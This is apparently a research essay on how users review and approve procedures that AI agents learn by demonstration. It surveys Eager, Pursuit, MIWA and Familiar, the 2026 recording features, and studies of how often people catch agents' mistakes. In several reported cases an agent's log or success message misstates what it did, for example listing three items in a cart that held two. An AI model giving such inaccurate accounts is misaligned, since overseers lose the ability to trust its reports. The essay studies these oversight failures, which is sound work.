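*EAGER* (Cypher, 1991) describes a system that ran in the background of HyperCard, Apple's program for building stacks of linked cards, and watched for repetition without asking the user anything. If a user copied the subject line of one message and then of the next, Eager displayed an icon and highlighted in green the item it predicted the user would choose next. Choosing that item confirmed the prediction, and choosing another made Eager revise its program. When the predictions looked right, the user could click the icon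 to have Eager finish the task.

Checking the predictions takes users little extra effort, because they do it during work they would have done anyway. They also see a specific object instead of a rule. After someone selects buttons 1 and 2, for example, Eager highlights button 3 without having to explain the sequence.

However, a highlighted action can't show when the program will stop. Cypher imagines a user who expects a system to delete every document in the current folder and then watches it delete every document on the disk. The highlights would all have been correct until the system reached the end of the folder. Eager reduced this risk by stopping at the end of the first group of objects, such as the last card in a stack.

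Seven people tried Eager without any instructions, and all of them were uncomfortable when it took control. Myers and McDaniel say users hesitated because Eager gave no information about when it would stop. That is plausible, but Cypher's paper reports the discomfort and the stopping problem without connecting them. After the study, Cypher made Eager save a copy of anything it was about to change and added a mode in which it paused for approval before each action.

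Three of the seven users clicked on the icon as soon as it appeared, without waiting to see whether the highlights matched their next steps, so the highlights did not protect them.

### Pictures and changeable sentences

Pursuit, a file manager from Carnegie Mellon University, displayed the whole program as a comic strip that grew during the demonstration. In *Graphical Representation and Feedback in a PBD System*, Modugno and Myers describe a user who copies the ".tex" files in a folder called "papers", moves the copies to a backup folder and compresses them. One panel shows the copies in "papers", the next shows them in "backup", and the last shows them with shorter icons. A label on the files shows the rule Pursuit inferred, that their names end in ".tex".

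Without that label, the pictures would look the same even if Pursuit had selected the files by date. Cypher and colleagues point out that a history made of screen images omits the data descriptions and may omit loops and conditions. The screenshots Anthropic keeps from a recording have the same limitation. They show the clerk opening Ana's email, which is consistent with every interpretation of the demonstration.

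Modugno and Myers preferred the comic strip to Peridot's questions because it didn't interrupt the user, and to Eager's highlights because it stayed on the screen. *Evaluating Program Representation in a Demonstrational Visual Shell* (Modugno, Corbett and Myers, 1995) compared the comic strip with a text version, which also used icons for files but wrote actions and loops as commands with keywords such as "foreach". Sixteen people who had never programmed each used one of the two versions.

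| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Create programs by demonstration | People with the pictures were twice as accurate. |
| Decide whether a program is correct or contains a bug | Both groups did well. The pictures led to better answers on complex programs, and the text led to faster ones. |
| Pick the program that matches a description | Both groups did well, with no reliable difference. |

The pictures therefore helped people create programs much more than check them. People in the checking tasks also had a written description of what the program should do. The clerk doesn't, and has to compare a skill with an intention nobody has written down. Because the text version looked like code, the study doesn't show whether pictures would work better than the plain English used in a 2026 skill.

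Marquise, a 1993 tool for making drawing programs, used English-like sentences. Myers and McDaniel explain that each choice in a sentence was a button that brought up other options when clicked. The clerk's version might read "Open the latest email", where clicking "latest" offers "latest from Ana". The clerk couldn't tell from an ordinary sentence that the agent had made a choice there. FlashProg's program view used a similar idea.

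Marquise's developers found it very hard to write sentences that were readable and contained the right options. Users who wanted a major change often couldn't work out which button to press. For instance, if the clerk wanted the agent to do nothing in months without a receipt, they might not think to look under "latest".

### Descriptions linked to the page

*MIWA* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that combines a written description with highlights. The tool uses WebRobot's method to learn a script for collecting web data, then translates the script into numbered steps. When the user points at "PHONE" in the description, MIWA highlights all the matching phone numbers on the page. The user can also run the script one item at a time, or correct a single action in the demonstration and have MIWA learn the script again.

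A written description can show users when a loop ends, but they may not notice that a step is missing. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a user, Alice, reads the description of her first script, tries a few items and approves it. The script has no step for moving to the next page, and she realizes this only when MIWA finishes the first page and stops.

MIWA also warns the user if an element is missing, empty, identical to the previous one or in an unusual format. When Alice accidentally includes the distance "0.2 mi" in a shop's address, MIWA flags the format. These warnings wouldn't help with the caterer's invoice, because it contains an ordinary PDF with an ordinary amount.

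Chen and colleagues tested MIWA with 24 computer science students, who each did one task with MIWA and another with Rousillon. Rousillon displays its program as blocks that the user can rearrange.

| Average | MIWA | Rousillon |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 min 58 s | 8 min 44 s |
| Attempts | 1.33 | 1.95 |
| Confidence in the script, out of 7 | 6.50 | 5.58 |

All but two of the students had at least two years of programming experience. The tools also differed in several ways, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't separate the effect of the description from that of the other features. Everyone eventually produced a correct script with MIWA, though eight needed more than one attempt. The confidence ratings therefore don't show whether a clear description would make people confident in a wrong script.

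MIWA shows the user only the shortest script it finds. When three of the researchers tried 29 more tasks, each solved 21 or 22, and some attempts failed because the correct script wasn't the shortest. Chen and colleagues suggest letting users compare several scripts. A user who sees only one has to judge it without knowing which others also fit the demonstrations.

Suppose the clerk meant "the latest email from Ana" but the agent learned "the latest email". The older designs would give the clerk these chances to find the mistake:

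| Design | What the clerk would see | When it could reveal the mistake | Cost to the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peridot's questions | "Should I open the latest email?" | If the clerk thinks of an inbox where that would be wrong | An answer for every inference |
| Eager's highlights | A green row in the inbox | When someone other than Ana has sent the latest email | Watching the run |
| Pursuit's pictures | The closed email, then the open one, with the label "latest" | If the clerk questions the label | Reading the strip |
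| Marquise's sentences | "Open the latest email", with a button on "latest" | If the clerk opens the list and it includes "latest from Ana" | Reading, and checking each button |
| MIWA's linked description | "Open the latest email", with the matching row highlighted | When someone other than Ana has sent the latest email | Reading, and pointing at each phrase |

On the day of the recording, the two kinds of highlight would mark Ana's email whichever rule the agent had learned.

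### What users of the 2026 products approve

When the clerk finishes recording, Claude displays a card that proposes a new skill. According to Anthropic's August 2026 documentation, the clerk can press "Save" or "Dismiss", and has to expand the card to read the skill. The clerk could therefore save the procedure without seeing the words "open the latest email". If Claude proposes a change to an existing skill, the card names that skill and offers "Update" instead of "Save".

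Anthropic recommends testing a custom skill with several requests and checking that Claude loads it. These tests can reveal a poor description of when to use the skill, but Claude can load the right skill and still open the wrong email.

As of the feature's launch in June, the instructions in OpenAI's *Record & Replay* mention only one approval. Codex asks for permission before it records the user's actions, when there is no procedure to check yet. After the recording, it drafts a skill that the user can ask it to refine. The next step is to start a new conversation and use the skill, so a clerk who doesn't ask to see or change the draft may first discover a misreading during a real claim.

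Both companies let users read the whole procedure in ordinary English, which Peridot and Eager didn't. A page takes a minute or two to read. But neither company's instructions describe anything like MIWA's links between a phrase and the objects it matches, or Marquise's buttons for the choices the system made.

### Approval while the procedure runs

The clerk has another chance to catch the mistake during a replay. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes confirmation at the end as the dominant approach, in which the agent completes the whole task and the user then inspects the result. For an expense claim, the clerk would be checking after the agent had pressed "Send".

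*Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) reviews eleven agents and catalogues ways to involve users before an agent acts. An agent can show its plan for the user to edit, preview the next action by marking the button it is about to press, or ask permission before a high-impact action. The preview is much like what Eager did in 1991. The catalogue doesn't measure which option prevents the most mistakes.

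Students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) didn't want an agent to interrupt them while it searched for files, but they wanted to confirm an email before the agent sent it. The study recommends a preview and an explicit confirmation before any action that can't be undone or that other people can see. It also suggests letting users set different rules for different types of action, such as having the agent always ask before it sends an email.

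This would put a confirmation before "Send" on the expense site, which is the action with consequences. But the agent made its mistake earlier, when it chose the email. By the time it asks for approval, the screen shows an amount, a category and Lee's name, all of which look plausible.

The four approval screens compared in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) show how much such a request can vary. Adapted to the clerk's claim, they might look like this:

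| What the screen includes | The clerk's version |
|---|---|
| The action | "Submit the form?" |
| The action and its details | "Send a claim for $640 under 'Travel' to Lee?" |
| The details, the relevant policy and a log in order of time | The same request, with the travel policy and a list of every step since the agent opened the inbox |
| The same facts, organized around their consequences | "Lee will receive a $640 travel claim based on a caterer's invoice." |

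The third and fourth screens contain the same facts, but on the third the clerk would have to find the caterer's name in the log. The fourth shows the name beside the word "travel", where the conflict is easy to see.

Frequent or obscure requests can lead people to turn approvals off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports about agents working with files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent approve actions automatically to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports fall into both groups. Because these are all incidents, they can't show how often a request for approval prevented one.

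If the agent paused before every action, the clerk would have to approve each click, including many that could do no harm. A single approval request before "Send" would take less time and could include the name of the person who sent the receipt.

The agent could also ask itself whether to go ahead before it submits the claim. *SEAM* (2026) stopped agents just before they confirmed an action and asked whether to submit or stop. When the fact that made a task harmful was on the review page, agents answered "stop" in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks, and the share of harmful tasks they confirmed fell by 17 to 27 percentage points. When they had read that fact in an email several steps earlier, they answered "stop" in 2% to 14% of cases, and asking made almost no difference to the share they confirmed.

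The clerk's agent would be in the second situation, because the sender's name appears in the inbox but not on the expense form. *SEAM* tested harmful tasks, so the percentages may differ for misread demonstrations. Still, copying the sender's name onto the final screen could help the agent as well as the clerk.

Finally, the clerk could try the skill on a new case and have the agent stop before "Send". A trial shows how the agent interprets the instructions, which the clerk can't learn from reading them. But with an ordinary inbox, the agent may get the right result while following the wrong rule. If the right and wrong rules give different results in one month out of ten, a trial on a random month has a 10% chance of revealing the mistake, and the clerk would need 22 such trials to raise that chance to 90%.

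### When the success check repeats the mistake

OpenAI's feature also drafts instructions for verifying the result, which might make the clerk more willing to approve the skill. However, the model infers these checks from the same recording as the steps. If it infers that the clerk chose an email because it was the latest, both the steps and the checks can include that assumption.

On the day of the caterer's invoice, some reasonable-looking checks would give these results:

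| Check | What it can catch | Result for the caterer's invoice |
|---|---|---|
| The site confirms the claim | A failed submission | Pass |
| The amount matches the PDF | A typing error | Pass |
| The agent opened the latest email | A click on the wrong row | Pass |
| The receipt came from the employee making the claim | The wrong email | Fail |

The third check could even do harm. If the agent had opened Ana's receipt, the check would report an error, and the agent might try to correct it by filing the invoice.

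The fourth check works because it depends on whose expense this is rather than which email arrived last. The model could have written this check without help, but if it had inferred that the sender mattered, it would probably also have written "the latest email from Ana" in the steps.

The effect of a shared mistake can be large. Let p be the probability that the skill has the wrong email rule, m the probability that an independent check would miss the resulting error, and s the probability that the check relies on the same wrong rule. On an inbox where the right and wrong rules disagree:

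probability of an undetected error = p × (s + (1 − s) × m)

Suppose p is 30% and m is 10%. If the check never shares the mistake, the probability of an undetected error is 3%. If it shares the mistake 80% of the time, the probability is 24.6%. If it always does, the probability is 30%, the same as with no check.

A more independent check needs information from another source. The clerk could state a condition, such as "only Ana's receipts", or the agent could compare the new claim with older ones. MIWA's format warnings similarly compare an item with the others in its column. The agent could warn the clerk that the caterer had never sent a receipt before. It would also warn about Ben's first receipt, so the clerk would have to decide which new senders to accept.

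### Approving a description or approving results

The instruction "Open the latest email and download the attached PDF" matches what the clerk remembers doing, so reading it may not reveal a misunderstanding. Inputs that distinguish between possible interpretations help an agent ask good questions, and they would help here too. The agent might run the draft on old mail without submitting anything, then report, "On 12 May, this skill would have filed the hotel's invoice instead of Ana's receipt."

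How many candidates the clerk's approval rules out depends on the case shown. Approving the result for an inbox like the one in the recording rules out none of the 54 candidates from the first demonstration, while choosing Ana's receipt in the caterer's inbox leaves only 18. Both take the clerk about the same effort.

Users can also spot misinterpretations in the results that they would miss in a description. "Enter the amount" looks correct until the agent processes Ana's hotel bill and enters the $380 balance instead of the $480 total.

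But approving a result doesn't show which rule the agent learned. Both "the latest email from Ana" and "the latest email from an employee" would select Ana's receipt over the caterer's invoice. The clerk could tell the two rules apart by reading the description, because the first excludes Ben. A description also covers cases that didn't occur in the old mail.

An approval screen could therefore show each uncertain line of the skill next to its result on a case where the likely readings give different results. MIWA does something close to this by linking phrases to matching elements, but it highlights them on the current page, where several readings may match the same elements. The clerk's skill has four uncertain choices, so four well-chosen cases might take a few minutes to check. If Ana's old claims all went to Lee, the agent would have to invent a case to test the choice of approver, or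 the clerk would have to spot the problem in the wording.

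## Do users notice when the system has generalized wrongly?

Even when an approval screen is well designed, the clerk still has to notice the mistake it shows. In two recent studies of language-model agents, people reviewing answers and computer code caught between 39% and 65% of the mistakes. None of them had taught the agent by demonstration, though. Nobody seems to have measured detection rates for systems that learn from demonstrations, and the only evidence is developers' impressions and a few observed cases.

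### Mistakes that users of demonstration systems missed

When CoScripter misread one line and the script went wrong, Lau reports, the system still announced that the script had finished successfully. This confused users, and few of them watched closely enough to see that it hadn't done the task. This is a developer's impression, and Lau gives no count of scripts or users. CoScripter made the mistake while interpreting a step at replay, so it wasn't necessarily a wrong generalization. But a wrong generalization can also end in a success message, as it does with the caterer's claim.

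*Automating iterative tasks with programming by demonstration* (Paynter, 2000) describes a user who missed a wrong generalization twice. Paynter built Familiar, a Macintosh tool that watched someone repeat a task in ordinary applications and offered to continue it. In August 1998, ten people tried it on two long tasks. One was to download 63 images from a server, convert them to another format, upload the results and delete the local copies. All ten used Familiar to automate repetitive work.

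One participant accepted a wrong prediction while teaching Familiar to upload the converted images. His program uploaded the same file sixty times instead of each file once. He didn't check the result, and nobody told him about the error. When he repeated the task, he accepted a wrong prediction again, with the same result. The last step of the task was to delete the local copies, which would have removed converted images that had never reached the server.

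Paynter gives several reasons. The man was in a hurry, had little experience with computers and trusted Familiar naively. He also had trouble reading its predictions, which appeared in AppleScript, a scripting language. Eight of the ten participants said they understood these messages, and he was one of the other two. This observation comes from a study, so it's better evidence than Lau's impression, but one person in ten isn't enough to show how often users notice errors. Other participants did notice poor predictions, but Paynter doesn't count those occasions.

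The best-known warning about programming by example comes from John Walkenbach, who wrote popular books about Excel. Mayer and colleagues quote him calling FlashFill "a great concept" that can also produce "lots of bad data". He expected most results to be right but thought users might miss the exceptions unless they checked very carefully. This was his expert opinion, and he hadn't tested how many exceptions people miss.

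*Toward Symbiotic Human-AI Interaction Focusing on Programming by Example* (Lee, 2017) reports an online study, run with Dugan and Bederson, of the mistakes people make when they teach by example. Of the 161 people who started, 137 finished the six tutorials and 30 finished the whole study. Most of those 30 knew no programming or only the basic concepts. The five main tasks included sorting numbers, picking out words longer than two letters, and extracting the prices of cars made in 2014 or later. Participants filled in a table with inputs, outputs and any steps in between, until the system found a single program for each step.

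| Mistake | Times found | Times it remained when the person gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a step the system needed | 92 | 30 |
| Giving examples that fit several programs | 29 | 11 |
| Entering inconsistent values or an unsupported format | 28 | 8 |
| Adding an unnecessary step | 15 | 5 |
| Writing a formula instead of an example | 11 | 7 |
| Ending up with a program that didn't fit the task | 3 | 2 |
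| Leaving an example empty | 2 | 0 |

Lee gives a total of 246 mistakes, but these categories add up to 180. The study measured the mistakes people made when giving examples, not whether they noticed a wrong program. Only the three programs that didn't fit the task come close to being wrong generalizations that users missed. Such programs may have been rare because the interface showed how many programs fit each step and didn't accept a step until only one was left. The 2026 recorders don't show the clerk this number.

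Some participants also received specific suggestions, such as adding a missing step. They solved 88% of the main tasks, compared with 45% for those who saw only the number of programs. However, so many people dropped out that the two groups may not have been comparable. In a later experiment with 133 people, Lee found no significant effect of feedback messages on success.

### How often people catch an agent's mistakes

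Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked twelve employees of a large technology company to check the work of Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent from Microsoft. Each participant judged whether the agent's answers to a series of questions were correct. The full record of the agent's actions was always available, alongside one of three kinds of summary that the researchers had written by hand.

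| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Text linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% |
| Checklist of requirements, with a list of assumptions | 65% | 100% |

Each kind of summary came with different questions, so some of the differences may reflect how hard the questions were. The groups were also small. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 catches out of 23.

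The list of assumptions is the most interesting part for a recorded procedure. The clerk's version might include "Assumes that the right receipt is in the latest email", which would expose the misreading. But the researchers wrote these lists knowing what the agent had done. A model that had not identified a second possible reading would not list its choice of the first as an assumption.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new interface around the checklist and tested it with twelve people. Participants found errors faster with the new interface, but their overall accuracy barely improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people who missed one with the original display. A clearer display could therefore save the clerk time but also make a wrong skill more convincing.

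People can also misunderstand an agent's record when looking for specific facts. *AgentGUI* (2026) asked eight people questions about what an agent had done, such as how it had spent its time and which files it had produced. They answered 80% correctly with a standard dashboard and 93% with a new interface. These figures measure comprehension, not whether people would have noticed a mistake without being asked to look for one.

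The study closest to the clerk's situation had people accept or correct work that had already passed an automatic check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills each used an agent to write six short functions. Two of the six contained a "silent defect", a mistake that the supplied checks didn't catch. Participants were told in the instructions that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

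Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They rarely skipped checking altogether, but much of what they did couldn't have revealed the problem:

| How far the person got | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that showed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 30 |
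| Fixed it | 26 |

The other two fixes came from people who found the defect differently. In one task, the function had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Similarly, rerunning a skill on the inbox from the recording may not reveal that it has generalized wrongly.

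Most people who missed a defect didn't suspect anything. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was a weak guide in the FlashProg study too. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.14 when they caught a defect and 3.49 when they missed it. They also spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they caught it, 10.8 minutes versus 5.8. Checking for that long might take the clerk more time than filing the claim by hand.

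### Plans, steps and permission requests

A user who sees an agent's plan beforehand has a chance to stop a mistake before it does harm. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than current ones. The agent carried out six simulated errands, such as booking a flight or arranging a television repair. Depending on their group, people could edit the plan, approve or change each action, do both, or do neither.

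One errand was to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The agent could perform only one action per step, but its plan put both transactions in the same step. In the two groups that couldn't edit plans, the agent always missed one of the transactions. Only 11% of one group and 20% of the other distrusted the plan. After the agent carried out the plan, 48% and 44% distrusted the outcome. Seeing the result helped much more than reading the plan, but more than half of each group still trusted an outcome with a missing transaction.

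Across all six errands, those two groups distrusted the three flawed plans about 13% of the time and the three correct plans equally often, so their answers gave almost no indication of which plans were flawed. Some of their trust in the flawed plans was reasonable, since the one for paying a credit card bill still led to the right result in about three-quarters of runs.

Approving each action helped with some errands. For a trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, the final result was right in 6% of runs when the agent worked alone and in 23% when users approved each action. Most runs with approval still failed, even though users could have rejected the wrong itinerary before the agent continued.

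Of the 124 participants who could respond to each action, 114 changed at least one, so most weren't simply pressing "Proceed". But when people could edit a correct plan for setting alarms, the success rate fell from about 92% to less than 80%. A clerk who distrusted everything might likewise replace a correct rule with a wrong one.

These counts don't give an approval rate, and an approval rate alone wouldn't show whether people notice mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 100 permission requests, 5 of which are wrong. A user who reads carefully and rejects those five approves 95%, the same rate as a user who rejects five at random and catches an average of 0.25 mistakes. To interpret the rate, researchers would need to know which requests the user should have rejected.

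### Why a wrong generalization is hard to see

The clerk may wait a long time for a case that shows the mistake. If the right and wrong email rules disagree in one month out of ten, the agent files an average of nine correct claims before the first wrong one. If the clerk catches 40% of wrong claims, roughly the rate in the coding study, it takes an average of 25 months to catch one. By then, an average of 1.5 wrong claims will have gone through.

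A FlashFill user can at least scan the whole column, and software can help them spot errors. Mayer and colleagues describe LAPIS, a text editor that highlighted unusual matches so that users could check those first. Such highlighting, like MIWA's format warnings, works only if the wrong items look different from the right ones.

Even when the case arrives, the agent's work can look sensible. Participants who accepted wrong answers from Magentic-UI most often said that its process seemed reasonable, and one said they might have followed a similar process. This reasoning is especially risky with a learned procedure, because the clerk supplied the process. The agent opens an email, downloads the PDF and enters the amount, just as the clerk did, so the claim will look right every month if the clerk judges it by those steps.

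The agent's own account can add to the impression. In an earlier study with Magentic-UI, also by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant ordered a pizza and some side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, but the cart contained only two. The participant believed the log, much as CoScripter's users had believed a success message for an unfinished script.

An accurate description can still leave out the part that matters, as the instruction "Open the latest email" does. In the same study, people asked how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three people noticed. It also assumed the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Two people noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to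 be watching at the right moment.

Missing results are even harder to notice because they don't appear on the screen. In another task, saving every tuna appetizer from a recipe site, five of the ten completed attempts were wrong, usually because the agent hadn't scrolled down to the appetizer section. Similarly, a skill that should file every unread receipt but files only the first would still produce one correct claim.

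Finally, people stop checking. One of the twelve people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed about everyday AI use said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others described checking less when they were busy or the stakes were low, which is often sensible. Peridot's users said yes to nearly every question even without a long record of success. Even people who notice something odd don't always check it. One participant saw that Magentic-UI wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

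A visible failure can make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In the coding study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed its checks. When a correct task came between the failure and the silent defect, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second situation, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, the clerk's extra care after the caterer's invoice could wear off by the autumn.

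Telling people what they missed may have a longer-lasting effect. Halfway through the coding study, participants saw which of their first three solutions had failed. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were better targeted and they interpreted the evidence correctly more often. Practice could explain some of this improvement. The Familiar user never learned about the sixty uploads, and he repeated the mistake on his next attempt.

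### Is the person who gave the demonstration the right one to check?

Unlike everyone else, the clerk knows what the recording was meant to show. Other people have to guess, and in Berkovitch and colleagues' tests they were wrong at least a fifth of the time. The manager who receives a $640 travel claim may have no reason to question it, but if the clerk sees the caterer's name on the receipt, the mistake will be obvious.

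But knowing what you want doesn't mean you can foresee where a procedure will go wrong. In the coding study, participants could reopen a written brief listing all the requirements at any time, yet they failed to fix 43 of the 71 silent defects. One of Lee's tasks tested foresight more directly. Participants had to teach the rule "not divisible by 4", starting with an example that kept 1 and 5 from the list 1, 4, 5. That example also fits the rule "not divisible by 2", so they had to add a number such as 2 to distinguish the two rules. Eight people needed several attempts, and three of them gave up, even though they had the exact rule in front of them.

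Neither study used demonstrations, but the clerk has the same difficulty thinking of an inbox where the skill would go wrong. The one documented case from a demonstration system also suggests knowing the intent isn't enough to notice an error. The Familiar user gave the demonstration himself and knew he wanted 63 different images on the server. He would probably have seen the problem if he had looked at the list of uploaded files.

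Sometimes the person who gave the demonstration hasn't decided what should happen. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and of the three people who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. Another participant saw that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided this was "probably good enough". The clerk may never have thought about who should approve Ana's claims if she moves to Kim's team. In that case, the clerk has no original intention to compare with the skill and has to make a new decision.

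Experience with the work may matter more than experience with AI. In the coding study, beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Prior use of AI agents made no detectable difference. If this carries over to office work, a clerk who has handled hundreds of claims might think of hotel deposits and misdirected invoices when reading the skill. A new employee who recorded the task in their first week would know what they meant to show, but might not yet know what else arrives in the inbox.
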